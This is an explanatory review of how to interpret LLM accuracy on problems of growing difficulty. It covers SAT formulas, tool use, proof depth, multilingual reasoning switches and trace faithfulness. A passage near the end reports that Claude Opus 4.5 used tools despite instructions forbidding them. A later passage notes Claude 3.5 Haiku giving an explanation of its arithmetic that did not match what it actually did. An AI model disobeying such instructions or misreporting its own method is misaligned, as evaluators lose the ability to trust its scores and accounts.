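The claim about R1 also depends on what makes a formula hard for a language model. Solvers take longest near 4.27 clauses per variable, and the models in the R1 experiment did worst there. But a model could do worst there without doing any search, so these formulas may be hard for solvers and models for different reasons.

A model that calls short formulas satisfiable and long ones unsatisfiable will be right almost every time at both ends of the range and about half the time near the threshold, so its accuracy will be lowest where a solver takes longest. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may use length as a cue in this way. This can't fully explain the study's main results, because models had to give a satisfying assignment for satisfiable formulas, but it could have helped them above the hard region, where "none exists" is usually correct.

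Other papers propose different measures of difficulty. *SATURN* (2025) argues that a peak in difficulty like the one solvers show is hardly observable when people or language models work through a formula step by step, and it estimates difficulty from the expected number of solutions. R1's performance was flat along a similar axis. *Beyond Clause Count* proposes measuring the difficulty of unsatisfiable formulas by proof complexity, which is how long a proof must be to show that no assignment works.

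The number of solutions can also be misleading. In one family of formulas that Es-sebbani and colleagues generated, some variables must each match, or be the opposite of, a free variable, which can take either value. Each such link takes two clauses, so 20 clauses fix 10 variables and exactly one assignment in 1,024 satisfies the formula, however many free variables there are. The models did much worse when there were more free variables, even though this raised the total number of solutions. Accuracy can therefore change a great deal while the satisfiability ratio stays the same. A model whose accuracy stays flat as that ratio changes may still be sensitive to whatever made these formulas hard.

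*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separated solver difficulty from clause density. Its formulas describe a network of points joined by lines. Each line is either on or off, and each point is labelled odd or even to specify how many of its lines must be on. Each line that is on is counted at two points, so the counts for all the points must add up to an even number. Verma chose requirements that add up to an odd number, so every formula was unsatisfiable.

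Half of the networks were shaped like ladders, and half were *expanders*, in which every part has many connections to the rest. The shortest proofs in resolution, a standard proof method related to how modern solvers work, grow exponentially with the size of an expander but much more slowly with the size of a ladder. The two sets had nearly the same number of clauses per variable, and no clause had more than three items.

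Verma measured a solver's effort by counting how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. With about 60 variables, this happened 51 times as often for expanders as for ladders. Five other solvers also found expanders much harder. The language models showed no such common pattern:

| Model | Correct on expanders | Correct on ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 22% |
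| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% |

Averaged over the three models, accuracy was only 1.7 points higher on ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on ladders and Mistral 17 points better, while Llama 4 did nearly 32 points worse. The shape of the network seems to have affected the accuracy of individual models, but not in the order expected from the solver's effort.

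The 51-fold difference in solver effort and the 1.7-point difference in accuracy also come from formulas of different sizes, which makes the contrast between them less striking. Verma compared the models' accuracy only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because the models were wrong too often on larger ones. For formulas with up to 24 variables, the solver's effort differed only by a factor of about 3.5. A small effect of solver difficulty could have gone unnoticed, especially with only 60 formulas of each type per model.

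Verdicts are a weak measure here too. All the network formulas were unsatisfiable, so a model would have seemed better at solving one type if it was merely more willing to call that type "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 was right on 100% of a set of satisfiable random formulas and 0% of a set of unsatisfiable ones. Mistral often gave no verdict, which counted as wrong.

Despite these results, formulas that are hard for solvers may also be hard for language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that formulas of this type are hard for both. The text lists many small clauses without indicating that together they impose a rule about odd and even numbers. Verma makes the narrower claim that a ranking by solver effort does not reliably predict which formulas a model will get wrong.

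R1's loss of accuracy in the hard region doesn't show that it searches like a solver, since models that don't search can also fail there. Verma's data can't show whether R1's accuracy falls as problems get harder for solvers. The only related model in his study, a smaller one trained on R1's outputs, gave no usable verdict so often that he excluded it.

### Changing the names and the order

Es-sebbani and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to rename the variables or reorder the clauses. Neither change affects which assignments satisfy the formula, so a model that searches like a solver should stay about as accurate.

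Verma tried this with pigeonhole formulas, a standard example of formulas that are hard for solvers. They encode the requirement that a number of pigeons fit into one fewer holes without sharing, which is impossible. As the number of holes rose from 3 to 7, the solver's backtracks rose from 7 to 7,100. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five standard versions unsatisfiable, so its accuracy stayed flat across this range.

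Verma then made 15 new versions of each formula by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the items within each clause. Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%, and it fell at all five sizes. Llama had therefore relied on something about how the standard versions were written. Such formulas may have been in its training data, or it may have used a regular pattern in the numbers.

However, recognising the pattern can't be the whole explanation. When Verma gave Llama satisfiable formulas that looked like pigeonhole problems, it wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of similar random formulas, so the resemblance sometimes misled it but usually didn't. The experiment also has only five original formulas, and Llama 4 showed almost no change because it already got the standard versions wrong.

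Since Verma changed names and order together, his result doesn't show which mattered. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that replacing variables with people, rooms or doors in fixed sentence patterns made little difference, but reordering the clauses affected accuracy in every family they tested. In the family with linked variables, problems were easier when the clauses were shuffled. They suggest that seeing related clauses together led models to commit too early to a wrong idea of the structure.

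A larger change in wording had a larger effect. When a language model rewrote the clauses as clues in a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models transfer poorly from familiar mathematical notation to stories and machine-readable formats. R1 may have a similar weakness, since Hazra and colleagues found that its search was much less organised when the problem was about a menu than when it was a list of numbers.

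Such changes are a fair test of whether a method depends on a familiar format, but they can also add work. When a formula is presented as a story, the model must extract the clauses before solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues turned their formulas into an equivalent problem about choosing points in a network, and GPT-5's score on pairs with 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Under the textbook conversion, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a network of 320 points, so the new problem is also much longer. Renaming and reordering barely change the length, so a drop in score is easier to interpret.

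A researcher who renamed the variables in R1's random formulas would have to check whether R1 still solved the same individual formulas, and compare this with how often its answers change when it sees an identical formula twice. Average accuracy would be the wrong measure, because the generator was equally likely to produce the original formula or the renamed one, so the average should stay the same whatever strategy R1 uses.

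## Boolean circuits of growing depth: a flat curve from running code

Claims about R1's strategy are hard to test because nobody can switch off its backtracking to see whether its accuracy falls. Running code is easier to study because researchers can take the tool away. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) compared models with and without code on a logic puzzle of adjustable depth. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) With code, two leading models stayed accurate at depths where their accuracy collapsed without it.

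### How the puzzle works

Each problem has a hidden formula made up of *terms*. A term is a group of switches, and it is on only when all its switches are on. The formula combines the terms by exclusive-or, so its output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on and 0 otherwise. The model receives a correct list of the first few terms and a table of new data, and must find the next term. A problem's depth is the number of terms already on the list.

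Every term has one switch of its own and several from a shared pool. In the new data, the next term's own switch is always on. All later terms have their own switches off, so they have no effect. The known terms' own switches are set at random.

A miniature example has four shared switches, P, Q, R and S, and two known terms:

- Term 1 is on when A, P and Q are on.
- Term 2 is on when B, Q and R are on.

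Term 3 needs switch C, which is on in every row, and two of the shared switches. There are six possible pairs.

| Row | A | B | Shared switches that are on | Output | Known terms alone would give | Term 3 must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | P, Q, R | 0 | 0 | off |
| 2 | on | off | P, Q, S | 0 | 1 | on |
| 3 | off | on | P, R, S | 1 | 0 | on |
| 4 | on | on | Q, R, S | 1 | 1 | off |

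In row 2, term 1 is on and term 2 is off, so the known terms alone would give 1. The output is 0, so term 3 must also be on. The same reasoning shows that term 3 is on in row 3 and off in rows 1 and 4. P and S are the only shared switches on in both row 2 and row 3, so term 3 consists of C, P and S.

The known terms mask the data. A solver without the list might assume that term 3 is on whenever the output is 1, in rows 3 and 4. It would then choose R and S, which fits all four outputs but is wrong. A solver that remembered only term 2 would choose P and R, which is also wrong.

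The real problems have 32 rows. In the experiments with small models, the pool had 12 shared switches and each term used three. That gives 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

Because the list of known terms is always correct, a mistake at one depth doesn't carry over to the next, but a deeper problem still takes more work. About half of the known terms have their own switch on in a typical row, so removing the mask from all 32 rows takes about 240 checks at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255. If a model got each check right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake made the answer wrong, its accuracy would be 79%, 13% and 2% at these depths. This is a rough estimate, since a solver may not need every row, but it means that a collapse without code could come from the same build-up of small errors as in the Tower of Hanoi.

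### Checking for shortcuts before testing any model

Koplow and colleagues simulated four kinds of solver to test whether a model could succeed without using all the information. One saw both the list of known terms and the new data, one saw only the data, one saw only the list, and one saw part of each. They ran the solvers on 2,000 generated formulas at each depth. Only the solver with the complete list and data stayed accurate as depth grew. The solver with only the list stayed near chance, while the other two often fell towards zero. As the miniature example suggests, a solver might do worse than chance because incomplete information can strongly favour a wrong answer.

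Part of this result can also be proved. The generator picks each term independently of the earlier ones, so the list contains no information about the next term, and no solver that sees only the list can do better than guessing.

For a solver that sees only the data, the proof covers one row at a time. Suppose the solver tries to tell from a row's output whether the next term is on. Its advantage over a coin flip is

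½ · |1 − 2ρ|^m

Here ρ is the probability that a random term's shared switches are all on, and m is the number of known terms whose own switch is on in that row. In the miniature example, ρ is exactly ½, so the advantage is zero whenever at least one known term's own switch is on. With 12 shared switches, the generator brings ρ closest to ½ by turning on 10 of them, which makes ρ about 0.545. With m = 5, the advantage is then about three in a million.

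A solver could still benefit from a row in which very few known terms are active. For 32 rows, the probability that at least one row has fewer than a quarter of its known terms active is at most 32 · e^(−g/16), where g is the depth. This bound is about 1% at depth 127, but at depth 31 it is 4.6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The proof doesn't rule out a solver that compares rows. The same hidden terms mask all 32 of them, so the rows together might reveal something that no single row does. Only the simulations address this kind of solver and solvers with partial information. The solvers Koplow and colleagues wrote for them did not find a shortcut, but another solver might.

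The researchers also proved that the puzzle is solvable at every depth. Once a solver has removed the mask, the remaining problem is equally small whether the list had 2 terms or 200, and the number of rows the solver needs does not grow with depth. A correct program should therefore have a flat curve.

### Results with and without code

Koplow and colleagues first tested small Qwen3 models on 3,000 problems at depths from 1 to 31. Without code, the weakest model did no better than guessing even at depth 1, and the best model's accuracy dropped sharply at around depth 15. With code, even small models could solve much deeper problems. At large depths, Qwen3-4B-Thinking often had to run and correct its program several times.

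Longer output alone does not explain the models' success. At depth 31, average token use rose by at most about 35% when the models had code, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens than they had without it. Another check separated writing a program from running it. The models kept the history of their work at depth 31, where they had been able to run code, but had to find the next term without running anything. Their accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%.

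The leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At depth 15 without code, Sol solved 10 of 10 problems and Opus 6 of 10. With so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. Both models' accuracy collapsed at depths 127 and 255 without code. With code, Sol solved 50 of 50 problems at depth 127 and Opus solved 49 of 50. At depth 255, Sol was right in 44 of the 46 responses it completed, and Opus in 49 of 50.

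Opus's curve with code was therefore flat between depths 127 and 255, although 50 problems per depth are too few to rule out a fall of several points. Sol's result depends on how unfinished responses are counted. Among completed responses, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, which could easily be chance. If Sol also had 50 attempts at depth 255 and the four unfinished ones count as failures, it scored 88%, and a fall that large would be unlikely to be chance. Which figure is better depends on whether the responses were unfinished because the problems were too hard or because of a technical limit.

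### What removing the tool shows

Comparing one model with and without code on the same type of problem is more informative than comparing two models, which differ in size, training and much else. Both leading models collapsed without code and were nearly perfect with it. Their success on deep problems must therefore have depended on running programs, which is strong evidence of a real change of procedure.

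As with programs for the Tower of Hanoi, much the same code works at any depth and the computer does the extra work, so the flat curve is not evidence of deeper reasoning inside the model. The model does have to copy more data into the program as depth grows. At depth 255, each row has at least 268 binary digits if the pool has 12 shared switches, so the 32 rows contain more than 8,500. Koplow and colleagues mention copying as a remaining source of errors.

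Failure without the tool doesn't show exactly what a model can do, either. A model trained to rely on code may be worse at working without it than a similar model that never had it.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses tool removal to classify individual tasks, counting a task as needing a tool if the model fails it without one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's internal activity before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. So the information needed to decide whether to switch to a tool may be present before the model writes anything. The labels are somewhat noisy, though, because a model can fail an easy task by accident.

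Comparing results problem by problem would also help, because an average that stays level when a tool is removed could result from many gains and losses that cancel out. *ReVision* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search and Python. The tools raised its average score on all six benchmarks but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

### Should code count?

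Koplow and colleagues argue that writing tools is an important part of generalization. The prompt contains the known terms and the data but no solution method, so the model has to work out how to remove the mask and write a program to do it. Without code, it also has to carry out thousands of small operations token by token. In their view, code lets the model concentrate on specifying the problem.

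A tool can also extend a model's range without doing the calculation for it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studied state space models, a type of network whose memory stays the same size however long the text is. It proved that such a model must eventually fail on tasks whose possible answers keep multiplying as the problems grow, even if it can write unlimited reasoning. With an external memory that it could read and write as often as it needed, a model trained on sums of at most 5 digits could add numbers of 1,000 digits. The model still decided each step of the addition and used the memory only to store the digits, so this flat curve is harder to dismiss as the tool's work, although the researchers had trained the model on step-by-step examples of the procedure.

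The argument against counting answers reached by running code is that a model may use code to avoid the reasoning the test is meant to measure. *From Proof to Program* (2025) used 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Access to Python raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but in comparisons of the reasoning itself, the versions without tools won up to 41.5% more often. Models with tools made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more mistakes of logic or assumption, and their reasoning became less coherent the more often they called the tool.

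Code does not always have this effect. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 to solve puzzles by finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids, and to state that rule. When the grids were images, access to Python improved both the answers and the stated rules, probably because o3 could use image-processing software. When the grids were text, more reasoning effort helped more than Python did.

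As with the coin totals, the answer depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to test reasoning with code, depth is a poor way to vary difficulty, because it hardly changes the program. A better test would make the program harder to work out, for instance by not telling the model how the terms combine.

### When the tester cannot see the tool

A test without tools is valid only if the model cannot use them. In January 2026, Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at depths 31, 63 and 127. Each model received 60 prompts, half of which told it not to use tools. Only Opus did well on those prompts.

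On closer inspection, the researchers concluded that Opus had often used tools despite being instructed not to. They could not determine exactly when it had used them, so they could not just remove the affected answers. The scores alone would have suggested that Opus could solve deep problems unaided and the other two models could not.

This is a general problem with hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains that the gpt-oss models can call tools in the middle of a reasoning trace, and advises developers not to show the raw trace to end users. If a service follows that advice and shows no other record of the calls, a tester can't tell whether the model ran code to get its answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of privacy in reasoning models, tested only open models, partly because many closed ones hide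 their traces. Providers may also process inputs and outputs in undocumented ways.

The safest solution is to run an open model on one's own computer, where no program runs unless the tester provides for it. With a hosted model, a tester can switch off the built-in tools and log the use of any replacement, safeguards that an instruction not to use tools doesn't provide. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra, which had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in medical prediction models. They disabled every built-in tool, supplied a single calculator that could run code but had no access to files or the network, and saved every call. A program then picked out calls in which the model tried to look inside the calculator instead of using it, so that the researchers could read them individually.

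### Proofs that are shorter than their labels

The simulated solvers test whether a problem requires all of its information. In logic benchmarks, a similar question is whether a problem requires all of its steps. Many generators start with a proof of the desired depth, say five steps, and turn its premises into the problem. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, call the depth of this proof the *planted* depth. The proof shows that five steps are enough, but a shorter one may exist.

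They measured how many steps are *mandatory*, that is, present in every possible proof under a given set of rules. Problems labelled depth 5 in the benchmark ProofWriter had an average of 4.7 mandatory steps. In another benchmark, FLD×2, the average rises only from about 0.8 at depth 1 to 2.1 at depth 5, where the smallest proof had about three steps. A nearly flat curve on FLD×2 would therefore be less impressive than it appears from the labels. These figures leave out the 35% of depth-5 problems that the researchers' rules could not derive, and a different set of rules could change the counts.

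Deeper problems can also be harder for reasons other than depth. Longer FLD×2 proofs more often use a general statement, and the benchmark tends to word these statements confusingly, writing "some" or "something" where it means "every". Among problems with the same labelled depth, such a statement lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 20 to 40 points.

Juran and colleagues then built problems in which every planted step is necessary and the general statements are clear. The table shows accuracy on problems where the premises either imply or contradict the statement in question.

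| Model | 1–3 mandatory steps | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

DeepSeek's curve stays flat even though the problems really do get deeper and another model nearly collapses on them. Giving the same answer every time can't explain this, since the models also scored 97% to 99% on problems where the correct answer was that neither conclusion follows. But we can infer little about strategy from this result. The longest proofs have only 20 steps, and a model that made no mistakes on the 166 deepest problems could still have a true error rate of almost 2%. DeepSeek may follow the same procedure as GPT-OSS and overlook fewer premises. GPT-OSS usually failed by reporting that a premise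 was missing, but the premise was in the text in every such error that the researchers traced by hand.

The same researchers trained small models on deep and shallow problems to see which made better training data. In an early comparison, both training sets used the same *neutral* examples, in which the premises neither prove nor contradict the statement. A model could therefore identify the neutral examples by depth alone. When the researchers matched the neutral examples to the rest of each set, the apparent effect of depth reversed.

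Another comparison kept the planted depth the same but varied the number of mandatory steps. Training on problems with more mandatory steps seemed to raise accuracy by 11 points on one test. But in those problems, the word "not" was a better clue that the statement contradicted the premises. After the researchers balanced the use of "not", 14 training runs showed no reliable difference on any of eight tests.

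A clue like this could also flatten the accuracy curve in a test. If "not" predicted the answer better in deep problems than in shallow ones, a model that relied on it would gain accuracy from the clue as it lost some from the longer proofs.

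## Mathematics in Bengali and Telugu: a change of reasoning language on harder problems

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) found that a small model reasoned in Bengali on easy mathematics problems and almost always in another language on harder ones. Its accuracy stayed about the same. Anyone who can read the reasoning trace can see such a change of language, whereas a service can hide that a model ran code.

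### From easy to medium problems

The problems came from *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 125 problems at each of four levels, all available in 18 languages. The low level has school word problems, and the medium level has university exercises and problems from entrance exams and easier competitions. The high level has problems from harder competitions such as the AIME, and the top level has olympiad problems and advanced mathematics.

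Shafique and Marchisio used eight of the languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu). They tested five models that write a reasoning trace and three that don't, and ran each model three times. They prompted each model to think and answer in the language of the question. Besides accuracy, they measured *thinking-language consistency*, the share of reasoning traces in the requested language, and *answer-language consistency*, the share of final answers in that language.

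The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Language | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, medium | Traces in that language, low | Traces in that language, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The language of the final answers changed too. The share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%, and the share in Swahili from 85.3% to 1.6%. Shafique and Marchisio think the model moves to its dominant internal language, which is probably English or Chinese.

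The Bengali curve is flat only between the first two levels. The model's averages over all four levels imply that, on the high and top levels combined, accuracy was about 23% for Bengali questions, 12% for Swahili and 18% for Telugu, and only about 3% to 7% of the traces were in the language of the question. Accuracy therefore fell even though the model kept reasoning in the language it had switched to.

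Even between the first two levels, a moderate fall in Bengali is possible, because with 125 problems per level the 3.4-point difference has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way. The 31-point rise in Swahili is far too large to be due to chance.

Other models behaved differently. Shafique and Marchisio define a *breakdown* as a drop in consistency of at least 30 points from one level to the next. In reasoning traces, the two small DeepSeek models each had breakdowns in five of the eight languages, while the other three reasoning models had none. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic, so a change of reasoning language can't explain how its accuracy in Arabic varied with difficulty. OLMo-3-7B-Think rarely reasoned in Chinese at any level, but the share of its final answers in Chinese fell from 77.6% to 13.9% between low and medium difficulty, and its accuracy in Chinese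 also fell.

### Why the switch may not explain the accuracy

Most evidence of a strategy switch is indirect because it comes from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the change is visible in the reasoning traces, which went from nearly all in Bengali to nearly none. A model builds each step on the text it has already written, so a model reasoning in English reaches the answer in a different way, even if the mathematics is the same.

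The switch may still explain little of the steady accuracy, because the low and medium levels contain different kinds of problem. *PolyMath* reports that ordinary language makes up 97.4% of the text of low-level problems but only 43.5% at the medium level, where the rest is formulas. One low-level problem is to calculate how much a woman earns from her ducks' eggs after she eats some and bakes with others. A model that reads Swahili poorly could easily misunderstand this and still solve an equation with a few Swahili words around it. Its accuracy could then rise from the low to the medium level whatever language it reasoned in.

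The formulas might also have caused the switch, since a model is less likely to continue in Bengali when the question contains less Bengali text. The difference between the problems could therefore explain both the change of language and the steady accuracy, without either causing the other.

Logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, avoid much of this problem. The solver works out who is which from their statements, and adding characters makes the puzzle harder without changing the kind of task. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models such puzzles with two to eight characters in six languages. In most cases, the models mixed languages more as the number of characters rose, which suggests that difficulty itself encourages a change of language.

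They measure mixing by entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of lines in each language. Entropy is zero if all lines are in the same language and highest if the languages have equal shares. A model that moved completely from Hindi to English would therefore score zero before and after the move. The rise in entropy shows that models mix languages more on harder puzzles, but not how often they stop using the language of the question.

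### Forcing the model to use one language

To find out whether the switch kept accuracy steady, a researcher could give the model the same problems at every level under three conditions: reasoning only in Bengali, reasoning only in English, and a free choice. If the switch was responsible, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Reasoning language | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali only | 48% | 15% |
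| English only | 75% | 51% |
| Free choice | 48% | 51% |

In this example, the medium problems are harder than the easy ones in both languages. The free-choice curve is flat because the model reasons in its weaker language on the easy problems and in its stronger language on the medium ones. If the model also scored about 50% on the medium problems when restricted to Bengali, switching languages would have made no difference to its score.

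Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, ran an experiment close to this one. They used the low, medium and high levels of the same benchmark and three Qwen3 models. To control the language, they started each trace with a sentence that announced it, such as the Swahili for "I will start thinking in Swahili". These are average results when the problem was in English but the reasoning was in Swahili or Telugu:

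| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 13.2% | 3.2% |

Each of these models scored 53.6% at the medium level when both the problem and the reasoning were in English. When the problem was in Swahili or Telugu but the reasoning was in English, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% at the medium level and Qwen3-8B scored 33.2% at the high level. Reasoning in Swahili or Telugu therefore lowered scores more than reading the problem in those languages did.

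The effect on Bengali is less clear. Zhang and colleagues grouped it with Indonesian, Malay and Thai, and Qwen3-8B averaged 44.8% at the medium level when it reasoned in these four languages, not far below its score in English. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a closer relative of the model that switched, fell more steeply, from 33.6% in English to an average of 17.8%. Either model's score in Bengali alone could be much higher or lower than its average.

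Given these experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would probably have done much worse on the medium problems if it had kept reasoning in Swahili or Telugu, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that model. Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can also do harm in itself. Some of the forced traces got stuck repeating themselves, and accuracy in Swahili and Telugu improved when the researchers detected these loops early and let the model try again.

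The top difficulty level could add little to such a comparison for models of this size. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) left it out because accuracy there was uniformly too low to compare languages.

Other experiments also found that the reasoning language matters, though they don't break down the effect by difficulty level in the same way. *PolyMath* reports that models did better when forced to think in English and usually worse when forced to use the language of the question. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles in Hindi, forcing three DeepSeek models to reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by between 44% and 115% in relative terms. Reasoning in the question's language lowers accuracy only slightly when the model knows that language well. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), scores in widely used languages typically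 changed by only one or two points.

Switching languages can also lower accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed English into its reasoning on 77.4% of MATH-500 problems written in Chinese. When they blocked all English words, its accuracy on these problems fell by 5.6 points. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, blocking English raised its accuracy. The model apparently tended to switch to English whether or not it helped.

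Shafique and Marchisio's results for Russian suggest that a switch of reasoning language may also have almost no effect. They tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which store the model's numbers less precisely. One compression method reduced the share of reasoning traces written in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4%, while accuracy on the Russian problems went from 37.6% to 37.0%. Compression changes more than the choice of language, so this is weaker evidence than a forcing experiment, but it is still a reason to test each language separately.

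### Counting changes of approach

It is harder to tell from a trace whether a model has changed its mathematical approach than whether it has changed language. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) counted keywords that usually signal a change of approach. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems. Level 0 contains ten solved problems, and levels 1 to 3 contain problems that were unsolved when the researchers collected them, ranked by their own judgement of difficulty. The table gives the number of changes per 1,000 tokens.

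| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

The rate rises at every step in all three models. Longer traces can't account for this, because the figures are per 1,000 tokens. On failed problems, DeepSeek's average trace shortened from 79,100 tokens at level 0 to 54,800 at level 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models give up on each approach sooner when the problem is harder. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, since at most 1% of any model's responses contained detectable loops.

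A model can change approach more often on harder problems without changing its strategy, though. If it always tries one method after another until something works, its trace will contain no changes on an easy problem where the first method succeeds, and five on a hard problem where the first five fail. Keywords are also a crude measure of these changes, because a word like "alternatively" can introduce a new method or just another way to write the same equation.

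The extra changes of approach did not keep accuracy flat either. None of the three models solved a problem above level 0, and Kimi K2.6, which changed approach most often, solved the fewest at level 0. Frequent changes may be a sign that a model is stuck. The researchers had to leave out closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because their makers hide the traces.

### What the length of a trace reveals

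A simpler measure is how much a model writes. If its accuracy stays level on harder problems while its traces get longer, extra work may be making up for the difficulty. If the traces stay the same length, the model may be using a method that needs no more writing on hard problems, such as recalling an answer or taking a shortcut. Both patterns also have other explanations.

Models often write longer reasoning traces when they fail. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on trivial puzzles to 5.7% on puzzles that are hard for people. Across the models tested, average output rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Length had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a separate measure of how efficiently the reasoning led to the answer. On HorizonMath, every model that Wang and colleagues compared also wrote more on average when it was wrong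 than when it was right.

Constant length is just as hard to interpret. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) showed models a map of a road junction and a photo taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They divided 200 examples into three difficulty levels by how long people took to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on harder examples, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 65% to 50%.

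A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the researchers had trained for the task wrote about the same amount at every level. Its overall accuracy was 43.9%, up from 34.3% before training. The constant length is weak evidence of how the model compared the map with the photo, because it had learned from short, structured traces written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and may have copied their format. The length might also mean that it relied on one simple visual cue, and Shin and colleagues found that it often settled on an answer too early.

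On the same test, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy was nearly flat from the easy examples (50%) to the medium ones (48%), then fell to 31% on the hard ones, where guessing would give about 30%. With roughly 67 examples per level, the difference between the first two scores has a margin of error of about 17 points, so accuracy may already have been falling. The model's traces also tended to get longer as the examples got harder, which fits a model that was reasoning at greater length and starting to fail.

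### Answers that are fixed before the reasoning ends

A trace is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model would have given the same answer without it. To test whether it would have, a researcher can stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this before the first sentence of each trace and after every sentence. For instance, if the answers to one problem were 12, 12, 18, 15, 15 and 15, the model would have reached its final answer by the fourth stop.

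They report that Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of cases on average, but this figure combines very different tasks. When the model only had to choose a suitable tool, 97.7% of its answers never changed. That share was 58.6% on multiple-choice questions and 19.4% on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Across all the models tested, between 8% and 31% of numerical answers never changed, so in mathematics the answer usually did change while the model was reasoning.

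Text after the last change still made up about 43% of the trace for Qwen3-4B on numerical problems, and between 32% and 67% on three harder benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME. Some of this text may be checking, which would be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. When the researchers used a program to predict when Qwen3-4B could stop, it cut about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points, so the later text sometimes mattered.

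This method could help to explain a flat curve if researchers applied it at each level of difficulty. A model that recalled leaked answers should often have the answer before it wrote anything, even on hard problems. A model that calculated its answers should need more of its trace as the problems got longer. An early answer would not prove recall, however, because the model may have done the whole calculation internally or, on a multiple-choice question, guessed correctly.

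### Whether a trace describes what the model did

The forcing experiments are strong evidence that a reasoning trace can be part of the calculation. Qwen3-4B solved far fewer of the same English problems when it reasoned in Swahili or Telugu, so the difference must come from what the model wrote. If the trace only described an answer the model already had, its language should hardly matter.

But a model can depend on its text without describing its method correctly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

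The model gave that explanation after its answer and had written no steps before answering. A trace written before the answer is more likely to be accurate, because the model can use each written result in the next step, but it may still leave out work done inside the network. For the same reason, R1's search-like traces on logic problems are evidence, but not proof, that it searched.

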